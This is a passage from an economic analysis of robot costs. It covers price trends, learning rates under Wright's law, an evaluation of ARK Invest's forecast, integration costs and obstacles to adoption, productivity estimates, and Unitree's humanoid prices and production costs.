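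In the growth model described in the first section, 30% growth required a saving rate of about 83% if each AI worker also needed a $100,000 robot. At the current price of $31,000 per robot, the required rate is about 44%, just above the 40% that Erdil and Besiroglu treat as high. But few robots can work without the rest of the system. If the robot is a third of the cost, a complete system costs about $92,000 and the required saving rate is about 79%. IFR's *Robot Investment Reaches Record 16.5 Billion USD* gives a similar ratio for the whole market in 2018, with $16.5 billion for robots alone and about $50 billion once software, peripherals and engineering were included. Cheaper robots alone would therefore reduce the required saving rate much less than cheaper systems would.

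### Chinese suppliers

Chinese robot makers have taken market share from foreign companies at home, with their share rising from 47% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, according to China Daily. Low prices are an obvious explanation, and Müller expects low-cost robots to keep attracting customers who have rarely or never used robots.

The effect is hard to see in the world average price, which rose by about 1% in 2024. A gain of ten percentage points in Chinese makers' share of their home market amounts to only about 30,000 robots, or 5% of world sales. Even if each cost half as much as the foreign robot it replaced, the world average would have fallen by less than 3%, and a small change in the mix of robots sold elsewhere could hide that. The average price in China would be a better test, but Jurkat and colleagues' series ends in 2019, at $32,000.

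Market share has not depended on price alone. Chinese makers' robot sales in China grew 15% in 2025, but foreign suppliers' sales there grew 27%, so Chinese makers lost two percentage points of market share, as Popa reports. Car makers in China bought a record number of robots that year, and they may be more willing than other buyers to pay for an established brand because a broken robot can stop a whole production line.

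Purchase prices can fall faster than the cost of robot labour if cheaper robots wear out sooner. A $10,000 robot that lasts four years costs $2,500 per year of service, the same as a $30,000 robot that lasts twelve. A short lifespan matters less if robots are improving quickly, since the buyer can replace an old model with a better one.

### Collaborative, warehouse and four-legged robots

Collaborative robots, or cobots, are arms designed to work safely close to people, often without a fence. ABI Research has their average price falling 2.2% a year, from $33,871 to $27,714. That would take about nine years, some of which may be forecasts. The lower price is only about a tenth below the 2024 average for all industrial robots, even though many cobots are small. Until recently, cobots had little effect on the overall average because they were a small share of sales, with fewer than 14,000 of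 the 422,000 robots installed in 2018.

Prices for warehouse robots are much harder to find. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) gives the number of transport and logistics robots sold but not their sales value, which is needed to calculate an average price. Amazon, which has one of the largest fleets, bought the warehouse robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and kept its products for its own use. It had more than 200,000 mobile robots working in its warehouses by the end of 2019, according to Jurkat and colleagues. Because Amazon does not sell these robots, even a large fall in their cost would not show up in statistics on robot prices.

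The largest price differences are among four-legged robots, which mostly do inspection, security and surveillance work. Denain and Rivière found that Chinese manufacturers, led by Unitree, have cut prices by more than 90% relative to the American company Boston Dynamics, and that entry-level models now cost about $1,600. The price of the average industrial robot fell 3.9% a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate a 90% fall would take almost 60 years.

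However, the 90% figure comes from comparing different companies' products, and the cheap models are probably less capable. A quality-adjusted comparison, like the one IFR made for industrial robots, would presumably give a smaller difference. Still, manufacturers made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, so the low prices have come with real production. Because most of these robots have no arms, they can walk through a factory and look for leaks, but a person or another machine has to do the repair.

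## Do robots get cheaper as more are made?

Industrial robots have become cheaper as manufacturers have made more of them. Estimates of the price drop for each doubling of the total number ever made range from 8% to 62%, depending on the price series and on whether the calculation corrects for inflation and quality. Estimates that correct for inflation but not quality range from 23% to 40%. For comparison, the price of solar panels, a well-known case of falling costs, fell about 20% per doubling.

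### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described a regular pattern in the cost of building aeroplanes. Each time the total number built doubled, the cost per plane fell by 20%. Economists call this pattern Wright's law, and a graph of it is a learning curve or experience curve. The formula is

c(N) = c(1) × N^(−b)

where N is the number of units made so far, c(1) is the cost of the first unit and b measures how steeply costs fall. Doubling N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). Wright's 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

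Suppose the first robot of a new type costs $100,000 and the learning rate is 20%. The second costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the eighth $51,200. After ten doublings of total production, the 1,024th robot costs about $10,700. Another ten doublings would take the total past a million robots, so a product tends to get cheaper quickly when it is new and more slowly once it is common.

Real costs change less smoothly than Wright's law predicts. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), which applies the law to investment decisions, adds a random shock to the cost in every period. A learning rate estimated from one or two doublings of cumulative production could therefore be heavily affected by chance, and most price series for robots cover no more than about two.

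### Estimates for industrial robots

An early estimate of the learning rate for robots was low. *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry* (Tani, 1987) estimated that the price of the more sophisticated robots then on sale in Japan fell 9.6% with each doubling of the total number made. The estimate used six yearly observations, from 1980 to 1985, during which the average price fell from 12.6 million yen to 7.7 million and the total number made rose from 3,300 to 84,800. Tani counted only robots made from 1980 on, regarding earlier models as primitive and their prices as unstable. If makers had already produced 5,000 such robots before 1980, the same price fall would imply a learning rate of about 13%.

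Estimating over a longer period requires the number of robots ever made. UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), a press release from the United Nations commission that published robot statistics with IFR at the time, gives total sales of about 1.5 million by the end of 2004. It also estimates that 1.12 million robots would still be at work if each lasted 15 years. This implies that makers sold about 1.12 million from 1990 to 2004 and about 380,000 before that, so the total doubled almost exactly twice in those 15 years.

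IFR's price index, which covers nearly the same period, fell from 100 in 1990 to 53.5 in 2005, or to 22.1 after adjusting for quality. Over two doublings, the learning rate is one minus the square root of the price ratio, which gives 27% without the quality adjustment and 53% with it. Forecasters usually adjust for inflation too, which raises these rates to 40% and 62%.

The early robot count is also uncertain because it includes single-purpose Japanese machines that IFR would leave out today. In the early 1990s, Japan was installing about three times as many robots as Europe and North America together. If a stricter definition removed half of the robots made before 1990 and a quarter of those made later, output would have doubled about 2.4 times instead of twice, and the rates before inflation would be about 23% and 46%.

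Adding yearly sales extends the count to later years. I-Connect007's *248,000 Industrial Robots Revolutionising the Global Economy* gives 60,000 robots for 2009, and The Robot Report gives 179,000 for 2013. The count has to use UNECE's forecast for 2005 to 2008. The total is about 4.6 million robots by the end of 2019 and 7.7 million by the end of 2025.

The table sets price changes against doublings of this world total. The later rows use average unit prices, without any allowance for quality.

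| Price series | Period | Doublings | Learning rate | After inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR index, unadjusted | 1990–2005 | 2.0 | 27% | 40% |
| IFR index, quality-adjusted | 1990–2005 | 2.0 | 53% | 62% |
| North America | 2005–2019 | 1.5 | 8% | 23% |
| South Korea | 2005–2019 | 1.5 | 14% | 28% |
| Germany | 2005–2019 | 1.5 | 15% | 29% |
| China | 2007–2019 | 1.3 | 30% | 40% |
| World average | 2011–2024 | 1.6 | 27% | 40% |

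Outside China, the rates after 2005 are clearly lower than before. UNECE had already noticed that nominal prices stopped falling after 2000, which it attributed to robots moving beyond car making into industries whose buyers wanted solutions tailored to particular jobs. Quality improvements could also account for some of the difference. If robots kept improving by 2% a year, roughly the pace that IFR's two indices imply for 1999 to 2005, the inflation-adjusted North American rate would rise from 23% to 36%. But 2% may be too high, because *Measuring Robot Quality*, a study of Japanese data from 1990 to 2018, found that quality improvement had slowed significantly.

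The 40% for the world average is probably too high. It starts from 2011, when, according to Robohub, 166,000 robots sold for $8.5 billion, or about $51,000 each. The yen was unusually strong that year, at around 80 to the dollar, compared with about 150 in 2024. A Japanese robot with a constant price in yen would therefore have cost about half as many dollars in 2024. Buyers also moved towards smaller robots. For a robot of fixed size and quality, a price drop of roughly 20 to 30% per doubling after inflation seems a reasonable guess for the past two decades, though nobody has the data to confirm it.

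### ARK Invest's forecast for 2025

Korus (2017) made a much bolder forecast in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, written for the investment firm ARK Invest and updated in 2019. Assuming a learning rate of about 50%, Korus expected industrial robots to cost less than $11,000 each by 2025, 50 to 60% below their price at the time, and annual sales to rise from about 380,000 in 2017 to 3.4 million. Factories installed 603,000 robots in 2025. The average robot cost about $30,800 in 2024, the latest year for which sales values are available.

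ARK's learning rate seems to come from an unusual price series. Korus wrote that prices had fallen by roughly half in the previous ten years, and the number of robots ever made about doubled between 2007 and 2017, which gives a 50% price drop per doubling. But in Jurkat and colleagues' data, only China's prices fell by close to half, from $51,000 to $29,000. The North American price fell by 13%, and the German price rose. ARK's starting price was also low. If $11,000 was 50 to 60% below the price at the time, that price was between $22,000 and $27,500, whereas IFR's figures give an average of $39,100 for 2018.

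Output doubled once more between 2017 and 2025. Even without the sales boom that Korus expected, a 50% learning rate would have cut ARK's starting price to between $11,000 and $14,000. It would have cut IFR's 2018 average to about $23,000 by 2024. The price actually fell 27% per doubling before adjusting for inflation and about 45% after. The learning rate was therefore less wrong than the forecast suggests, at least in real terms, although some of the fall reflects cheaper Chinese sales and smaller robots. Much of the forecast's error came from starting at too low a price and ignoring inflation.

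The demand forecast was much less accurate. ARK based it on how strongly sales had responded to falling prices earlier in the decade. For sales to grow ninefold while the price falls by 50 to 60%, each 1% cut in price has to raise sales by 2.4% to 3.2%. Between 2018 and 2024 the response was closer to 1%. Companies spent about the same amount on robots in 2024 as in 2018 but bought 28% more of them. If the price had reached $11,000 and total spending had stayed at $16.7 billion, they would have bought about 1.5 million robots, less than half the number Korus forecast.

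Cheaper robots probably had a weak effect on adoption partly because halving the price of a robot makes a complete working system only about a sixth cheaper. Wages matter too, since companies in Tani's model compare the price of a robot with a worker's pay. With wages growing 4% a year, the model gave Japan roughly ten times as many advanced robots by 1995 as it did with flat wages.

Korus expected better software to raise sales even further. AI improved a great deal from 2018 to 2025, but installations grew by only about 5% a year. The Boston Consulting Group, which Korus criticised as far too conservative, had expected a price of about $24,000 by 2025 because it thought material costs would keep prices from falling much further. Even that forecast was too low by IFR's measure.

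### Learning rates in other industries

Learning rates for other products give some idea of what to expect from robots. Ayres and Funk (1987), in *The Economic Benefits of Computer-Integrated Manufacturing*, found that costs typically fell by 10 to 40% with each doubling of cumulative production. Electronic products were near the top of this range, and oil refining and Ford's Model T were lower.

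Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) lists how many times production must double before the cost halves, based on estimates from Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020). The table converts these figures into learning rates.

| Sector | Doublings to halve the cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |
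| Hardware industries | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Energy industries | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Chemical industries | 1–10 | 7–50% |

The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues, who studied how much research it takes to keep raising productivity. Applying these figures to production assumes that research grows in step with output, which may not be true.

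Davidson and Hadshar write that they have no trustworthy data on robots. Their only robot entry is from ARK, which they note doesn't provide its raw data. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times for each halving of the cost, a learning rate of 13 to 50%. The estimates from inflation-adjusted robot prices fall inside that range unless they are also adjusted for quality. Many of the estimates for other industries do too, so the range rules out very little.

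### Ten doublings for humanoids

Even modest differences in the learning rate, the percentage by which the price falls each time production doubles, lead to very different prices once production grows a thousandfold. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts with humanoids that cost about $100,000 each and production of perhaps 10,000 a year. Solar panels had a learning rate of 20%, which Todd considers a reasonable middle value in the 5 to 40% range seen in other industries. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so at 20% the price would fall to about 11% of its current level (0.8^10), or roughly $10,000, about what it costs to make a car.

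Wright's law depends on the total ever made, whereas Todd uses annual production. That makes little difference if output grows at a steady rate, because the two then rise in proportion. The choice of learning rate has a far greater effect:

| Learning rate | Price after ten doublings (today = $100,000) |
|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 |
| 10% | $34,900 |
| 20% | $10,700 |
| 30% | $2,800 |
| 40% | $600 |
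| 50% | $98 |

If the cost of a humanoid robot fell by 50% with each doubling of cumulative production, which is ARK's rate, it would cost less than a pair of good shoes after ten doublings. That price is implausible, so a rate that high can't last for ten doublings. At Tani's rate of about 10%, a humanoid would still cost more after ten doublings than an average industrial robot does now.

Todd thinks the price could eventually fall well below $10,000, because a humanoid needs only about a tenth of the materials in a car. That would suggest a price of $1,000, which Todd doubles to $2,000 because the parts for fine motor control may remain hard to make. At $2,000, an 80 kg robot would cost $25 per kilogram, compared with $1,250 for today's $100,000 humanoid and about $7 for a 1,500 kg car that costs $10,000 to make. The $2,000 estimate therefore requires the cost per kilogram of precise motors,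 gears and sensors to fall close to that of car parts.

### Does making more robots cause the fall in price?

Prices might have fallen over these years even if production had not grown, because materials, computers and engineering knowledge were all improving. Total robot output was also rising, by almost 10% a year between 1990 and 2004. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) explains why the effects of general progress and growing output are hard to separate. If total output grows exponentially, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of output also falls by a fixed percentage each year, so the same price data fit both explanations equally well.

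The two explanations imply very different prices if production suddenly speeds up. IFR's unadjusted price index fell by about 4% a year from 1990 to 2005, or 27% per doubling of production. Suppose manufacturers then made enough robots for ten more doublings in five years. If production drives the price down, the price would fall by 96%. If it falls with time regardless of production, it would fall by only 19%. Forecasts of very cheap robots within a few years of a production boom therefore assume that production drives the price down.

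The best evidence that making more of a product lowers its price comes from wartime production. Governments ordered weapons during the Second World War because they needed them, not because the weapons had become cheap. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* describes research which found that prices fell faster as production soared, then returned to a slower decline when the war ended and demand shrank. That pattern is hard to explain by time alone. But this evidence comes from weapons made in wartime, and Our World in Data also warns that most products, including bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, do not follow Wright's law.

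Research could be a third cause. A larger market makes it worth spending more on better designs, so a price may fall because of engineering work that sales merely funded. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes models with separate learning rates for production and research, which should predict costs better when the two grow at different speeds. If AI made engineering research much cheaper, robot costs might fall before production had grown much. But *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) lists the difficulty of putting new techniques into practice, including renewing infrastructure and training workers, among the possible reasons learning slows. Better designs from AI would not by themselves remove that difficulty.

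### Materials

Materials get cheaper much more slowly than assembly. Wright found that raw material costs for aeroplanes fell by only about 5% per doubling, a quarter of the rate for the whole plane. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* suggests that these material costs may already have been close to a minimum.

If materials account for $30,000 of a $100,000 humanoid's cost and get 5% cheaper with each doubling, while the rest gets 20% cheaper, then after ten doublings the materials still cost $18,000 and the rest costs about $7,500. The total is about $25,500, instead of Todd's $10,000. Materials then make up 70% of the cost, and the next doubling cuts the total by only 9%.

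Korus replied that 3D printing could cut the use of materials by up to 75% without making robots perform worse. A one-off saving of that size would bring the materials in this example down to $4,500 and the total to about $12,000. Designers can also switch to cheaper materials, which is one reason a cost floor is hard to predict. But average robot prices have stayed far above ARK's forecast, so any such savings have not yet been large enough to bring prices down to that level.

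### Which robots should count?

The estimated learning rate depends on which robots are counted. China's robot prices halved in real terms between 2007 and 2019. The world total doubled 1.3 times over that period, which gives a learning rate of 40%. If only Chinese sales count, the total doubled about five times, from perhaps 22,000 robots in 2007 to about 780,000 in 2019, which gives a learning rate of about 13%. The 2007 figure is an estimate based on the roughly 7,000 robots China had at the end of 2004 and its purchases of a few thousand a year.

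For China, the world total is the better measure of experience, since foreign companies with long experience supplied many of the robots. The estimate also depends on the units used. *Learning curves and technology assessment* (McDonald and Schrattenholzer, 2002) measured experience with energy technologies by total installed capacity. The nearest equivalent for robots would be something like total lifting capacity, which has probably grown more slowly than the number of robots.

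How soon humanoids become cheap could depend on whether they are a new product or a continuation of industrial robots. Suppose makers have built 20,000 humanoids so far, the price is now $100,000, and makers go on to build 20 million. If humanoids are a new product, that is ten doublings, and at a 20% learning rate the price falls to about $10,700. If they continue the history of industrial robots, of which factories have already bought 7.7 million, another 20 million is less than two doublings, and the price falls only to about $66,000. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because hands and walking legs are new, while motors, batteries and computer chips have long histories in other products.

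Humanoids may also be too new for the learning curve to apply. According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, a learning curve holds only after a product reaches the market commercially, and costs may rise until then. Tani similarly left out early Japanese robots because they cost less than the better models that followed. If most buyers still want humanoids for research or marketing, today's $100,000 may be a poor starting point for the curve. A version that can work a full factory shift might need stronger motors, better hands and longer-lasting parts, which could raise its cost before it starts to fall.

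## What has slowed the spread of robots, and what have they added to growth?

Robots have spread slowly mainly because the robot itself is a small part of the cost of automating a job. Companies also have to pay for grippers, safety equipment and engineering work, which don't get cheaper when robots do. Small factories often can't spread these costs over as many products as large ones can. The best-known estimate is that robots have added 0.36 percentage points a year to growth across 17 countries, but that estimate is probably too high.

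### How much a cheaper arm helps

*The Robots Nobody Bought*, a blog post by The Body Problem about US survey data, describes what a buyer pays for besides the arm: a fixture that holds each part at the right angle, a safety cage, and perhaps three weeks of teaching the robot to find the part on that particular bench. IFR's estimate that the robot is about a third of the cost of a system is an average, and some jobs cost far more. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that integration can add up to four times the cost of the equipment, which would make the robot a fifth of the total.

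Companies often judge an investment by its payback period, the time needed for the savings to cover the cost. Suppose a robot arm costs $30,000, close to the 2024 world average, and the rest of the system costs $60,000. If the factory runs one shift, the robot saves $30,000 a year in wages after power and maintenance costs.

| Case | Arm | Everything else | Total | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
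| Starting point | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | 3 years |
| Arm at half price | $15,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 | 2.5 years |
| Free arm | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | 2 years |
| Everything else at half price | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | 2 years |
| Starting point, two shifts a day | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | 1.5 years |
| Integration at four times the arm | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 | 5 years |
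| The same, with the arm at half price | $15,000 | $120,000 | $135,000 | 4.5 years |

Halving the price of the arm shortens the payback period by six months. Running a second shift shortens it by a year and a half, because the robot then saves two workers' wages instead of one. A factory with enough orders for two shifts would therefore recover the cost of a robot at today's price sooner than a one-shift factory would if the arm were free.

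A robot is also less likely to pay for itself if the product changes often. A company can reuse an arm for 12 years, but much of the tooling and programming suits only one product. Over 12 years, the $30,000 arm costs $2,500 a year, ignoring interest. If the product stays the same for six years, the rest of the system costs another $10,000 a year, and the robot easily pays for itself. If the product changes every two years and the company has to redo all the integration, the rest costs $30,000 a year. The total, $32,500 a year, is more than the robot saves. Halving the price of the arm would cut that by only $1,250 a year, and the company would still lose money.

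Unpredictable demand is another reason for companies to keep workers. Fornino (2021) models companies that cannot predict their sales and can hire and fire workers quickly, but find it costly to add or remove machines. Such companies may keep employing people even when a robot would do the same work more cheaply, because they can't easily get rid of the robot when orders fall. Fornino fitted the model to US manufacturing data and found that cheaper robots displaced relatively few jobs, while more productive robots, or lower costs of adding and removing them, had much larger effects. These results come from a model, but they agree with the arithmetic above.

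### Which companies use robots

The best evidence on who buys robots comes from US government surveys. In the 2019 Annual Business Survey, the Census Bureau asked more than 300,000 companies about their use of robots and other technologies between 2016 and 2018, and 68.7% responded. Acemoglu and colleagues weighted the answers to represent all US employers and found that 2% of companies used robots, but that these companies employed 15.7% of workers. About half of the users reported low use, and fewer than one in five reported high use.

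The Census Bureau has also surveyed individual factories. *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2018 and 2019 results, and *The Body Problem* reports the 2022 and 2023 figures.

| US survey | Coverage | Share using robots | Share of workers employed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–18, companies | All industries | 2.0% | 15.7% |
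| 2016–18, companies | Manufacturing | 8.7% | 45.1% |
| 2023, companies | All industries | 1.3% | – |
| 2023, companies | Manufacturing | 8.3% | – |
| 2018, factories | Manufacturing | 9.8% | 22.5% |
| 2019, factories | Manufacturing | 11.1% | 25.7% |
| 2022, factories | Manufacturing | 6.4% | about 25% |

The share of manufacturing workers at employers that use robots is much higher in the company survey because it counts all the workers at a company with ten factories even if only one factory has a robot. Neither measure gives the share of workers whose jobs a robot could take, since many people at a robot-using factory work in offices or on other lines.

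Robot use does not seem to have spread much in these years. The fall from 11.1% to 6.4% of factories probably reflects a change in which factories the Census Bureau counted, because the share of workers hardly moved. Its earlier survey went only to the larger third of factories. The newer data are also rough, with a 60% response rate, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025). Still, if cheaper robots had brought in many new buyers, the share of manufacturers using robots should have risen in the company survey, but it went from 8.7% to 8.3%.

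Company size explains much of the difference in robot use. An official table, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services*, shows that about 1.2% of companies with one to four employees used robots, compared with 5% of those with 50 to 99. Part of this gap arises because many tiny companies are law offices or dry cleaners, which have little use for robots. The Body Problem therefore looked only at companies that considered robots relevant to their business. In the 2023 survey, about 19% of the smallest such companies used robots, against 79% of those with at least 25,000 employees. The figure for the largest companies is imprecise because there are only a few hundred of them, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. The equivalent shares for specialised software were 78% and 92%, so small companies evidently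 buy new technology when it is easy to install.

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the pattern with fixed costs. In their model, a company pays a fixed sum to automate each task, however much it then produces. A $60,000 integration cost comes to 6 cents a part if the robot makes a million parts, but $12 a part if it makes 5,000, which may be more than the robot saves in wages.

Danish companies also seem to treat robots as occasional large projects. Humlum (2019), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, used customs records to identify robot buyers and found that they spent $311,000 on average. About 71% invested in only one year. If the $311,000 covered only the robots, and robots made up one-third of the project cost as in IFR's ratio, a typical project would have cost more than $900,000, which few small companies could afford. In a later version of the paper, Humlum (2021) found that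 adopters expanded output, laid off production workers and hired technical staff. Companies without such staff would presumably find robots harder to run.

*Robot Adoption at German Plants* reports that plants in Germany were more likely to adopt robots if they were large, exported goods or had many low-skilled workers, and that other researchers found the same in Spain. It also cites research finding that Chinese companies bought more robots when minimum wage rules raised their labour costs. High wages shorten the time a robot takes to pay for itself, as does running a second shift.

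Robots also cluster in particular places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a US metropolitan area with at least one integrator was 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to have an unusually large number of factories with robots for its mix of industries. Integrators may set up where robots are already common, so this does not prove that they cause adoption. But a factory far from any integrator probably pays more for installation and waits longer for repairs. Expanding robot use rapidly would require many more integrators, or software that could do much of their work.

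### The jobs robots do, and the jobs left to people

Robots are most common where companies make large numbers of nearly identical things. Electronics and car makers together bought almost half of the world's robots in 2024. In the United States, 39.3% of workers in transport equipment were at factories with robots in 2018, compared with 27.3% in electrical equipment and 3.8% in leather goods. By 2022 the share in transport equipment had reached 49%.

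Spending on robots is a little less concentrated by industry than installations are. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Capital Expenditures for Robotic Equipment* puts spending by US manufacturers at $7.3 billion in 2022. Car makers and their suppliers spent $2 billion, and makers of semiconductors and other electronic components spent $1 billion. Food manufacturers spent $1.1 billion, more than their small share of robot installations might suggest, though this survey also covers service robots. Retailers spent $3.6 billion, up from $1.3 billion the year before. Much of that was probably for warehouses, where robots carry goods of many shapes without special tooling.

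In factories, robots mostly do heavy or repetitive work such as welding, painting, sorting and some assembly. Acemoglu and colleagues give stitching shoes as an example of a job that is still hard for robots because it requires fine finger control, which helps explain the low figure for leather goods. The Body Problem also gives as examples small workshops that make a hundred different parts a month, and jobs in which the worker has to feel how parts fit together.

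Companies have also automated a lot of work without robots. Textile mills, for example, spin and weave with single-purpose machines. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023), about as many manufacturing workers were at companies automating with single-purpose equipment as at companies automating with robots. Robot counts therefore understate how much physical work machines already do. They may also overstate how much work is left for robots, because a company has little reason to buy a robot when a cheaper single-purpose machine can do the job.

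In a 2023 survey, 55% of US manufacturers said robots were "not applicable" to their business. That could mean that no robot can do the work, or that the company decided installing one would cost too much. Cheaper integration would help only the second group, and the survey does not separate the two.

### Estimates of the effect on productivity

The most influential estimate of what robots add to growth comes from *Robots at Work*, by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018). The paper combines IFR's robot counts with data on output and hours worked by industry in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. It compares changes in robots per hour worked with changes in labour productivity, the value each hour of work produces.

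Industries that are growing quickly for other reasons may also buy more robots, so a simple comparison could mislead. Graetz and Michaels therefore looked at the jobs people did in each industry in 1980, before robots were common. An industry that employed many welders and painters was likely to buy robots once they became cheap, whether or not it was doing well at the time. Differences in robot use predicted from those 1980 jobs should give a better estimate of what robots caused. Graetz and Michaels concluded that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, with no significant fall in total hours worked. Over the 14 years, that would have made workers about 5% more productive.

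Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work? Pitfalls of Industry-Level Data*, later found a considerably smaller effect on productivity when they included only manufacturing and mining. Many of the other industries in the original comparison, such as most services, had hardly any robots. Factories differ from hotels and schools in many ways besides their use of robots, and some of the original effect may have come from those differences.

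The robot counts also have problems. Jurkat and colleagues found that the share of robots IFR could not assign to an industry fell sharply after 2005, so for most of the years Graetz and Michaels studied, researchers had to guess where many robots worked. IFR's figures for the United States also included Canada and Mexico until 2011. Replacing IFR's 12-year rule with a constant yearly loss, typically 10%, changes the estimated size and growth rate of the robot stock.

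Studies of local areas also have to estimate where robots are, because the IFR has no data on their location within a country. Researchers usually divide an industry's national total according to where its workers live. In *Robot Hubs*, Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues looked at car making and related industries and found that, in the quarter of US states with the lowest robot use, less than 1% of factories had robots on average, compared with 39% in the highest quarter. Dividing robots by employment would assign many of the second group's robots to the first. This matters more for research on local jobs and wages than for Graetz and Michaels, who compared whole countries.

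Data on individual companies avoid these problems but can overstate how much robots add to growth. Acemoglu and colleagues found that US companies using advanced technologies had 11.4% higher labour productivity than similar companies without them, although this covers software and AI as well as robots. Studies in France, Spain, Denmark and Canada also found that productivity grew faster at companies that adopted robots. But as Acemoglu et al. (2025) note in a study of the Netherlands, adopters are usually more productive to begin with, so robots may not be the cause. Adopters also take customers from competitors. If one company gains $10 million in sales and its rivals lose $8 million, national output has risen by only $2 million, and a study of the first company alone would make the gain look five times as large.

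### Spending on robots compared with world output

Buyers spent $16.7 billion on industrial robots in 2024, about 0.015% of world output of roughly $110 trillion. Tripling that spending to cover complete systems gives $50 billion, or 0.045% of output. In the United States, robotic equipment of all kinds made up 1.1% of companies' equipment spending in 2022.

Spending this small can't add much to growth unless the returns are enormous. If every system paid for itself in two years, each dollar would add 50 cents a year to output, and $50 billion of new systems would add $25 billion. That is about 0.02% of world output, before subtracting the robots that wear out. To add 0.36%, or about $400 billion, each dollar would have to add $8 a year and so pay for itself in six to seven weeks.

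Companies were not spending a much larger share of output on robots in the earlier period that Graetz and Michaels studied. Makers sold about 75,000 robots a year between 1990 and 2004. Even at $80,000 each, close to the North American price in 2000, that comes to $6 billion a year, or about 0.02% of world output at the time. The 17 countries they studied probably spent somewhat more than the world average, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

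Part of the estimate seems likely to come from other investments that companies made at the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that factories with robots also spent more on computers and other equipment. In the company survey, 88% of robot users also had single-purpose automatic machines, and 90% had specialised software. A study that measures only the robots would tend to credit them with some of the gains from these other investments. Robots could also be worth more than the wages they save, for instance by reducing faults or letting a factory redesign its whole production line, but this seems a less likely explanation.

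Robots' small contribution to growth so far is weak evidence about what they could add if companies bought far more of them. If each dollar spent on robot systems added 50 cents of output, raising world growth from 3% to 30% a year would require spending 54% of world output on them, about 1,200 times the current share. Returns would probably be lower at that scale, unless robots became much cheaper or could do much more.

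### Could AI make robots easier to install?

The main objection to all this evidence is that it comes from robots that people had to program for each task. If AI let a robot recognise parts, plan its own movements and learn a job from a demonstration, much of the engineering work would disappear. Suppose engineering and programming make up $40,000 of the $60,000 in integration costs in the earlier example, and AI cuts that by three quarters. The whole system would then cost $60,000 instead of $90,000, the same saving as if the robot arm were free.

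The effect would be larger for companies whose products change often. With integration at $30,000, a robot on a product that lasts two years would cost $17,500 a year instead of $32,500, and would save the company money instead of losing it. AI could therefore make robots profitable for many short production runs where a cheaper arm would not. It might also let robots do some of the work that manufacturers now call "not applicable".

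However, some of the cost is for physical equipment. A robot that can see still needs a gripper that suits the part, a way of bringing parts within reach, and protection for the people nearby. AI might help engineers design this equipment faster, but someone would still have to make and install it.

There is little evidence yet that AI has reduced integration costs much. IFR wrote in September 2026 that easier programming and system integration were lowering deployment costs and attracting new kinds of customers, but it gave no figure, and it represents companies that sell robots. The latest US surveys, from 2022 and 2023, are too old to settle the question.

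Sales in 2025 do not yet show a change either. Most of the growth came from Chinese industries that were already among the largest buyers, while food and textile companies there installed fewer robots. If AI had made robots much easier to install, the largest gains should have come from industries and small companies that had few robots before. Buyers may need more time, because a factory that plans its equipment two or three years ahead would only now be installing robots it chose in 2023 or 2024.

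General-purpose robots, including humanoids, are meant to work in places built for people, so they might avoid much of the cost of special equipment. A buyer would still have to pay for the robot and make sure it works reliably.

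## What do humanoid robots cost, and how much useful work do they do?

Humanoid robots are already cheaper than many forecasts assume, at least in China. Unitree, the Chinese company that shipped the most humanoids in 2025, sold them for about $24,000 on average, down from about $85,000 in 2023, and spent about $9,000 making each one. But few humanoids do paid work, and Unitree still sells its humanoids mainly to universities and research institutes. A humanoid that works slowly or needs constant supervision can cost more per hour of useful work than a person, even if the robot is free.

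### Unitree's prices and costs

The most detailed figures come from *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), the draft prospectus for the Shanghai share listing of Unitree (宇树科技). The table divides the prospectus's totals for humanoid revenue and production cost by the number of robots sold and converts the results at 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Average production cost | Gross profit per robot |
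|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | $84,800 | $10,500 | $74,300 |
| 2024 | 412 | $37,200 | $11,400 | $25,800 |
| 2025 | 5,215 | $23,800 | $8,800 | $15,000 |

China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) puts Unitree's 2025 shipments at more than 5,500 robots. That count probably includes some robots that Unitree had not yet recorded as sales.

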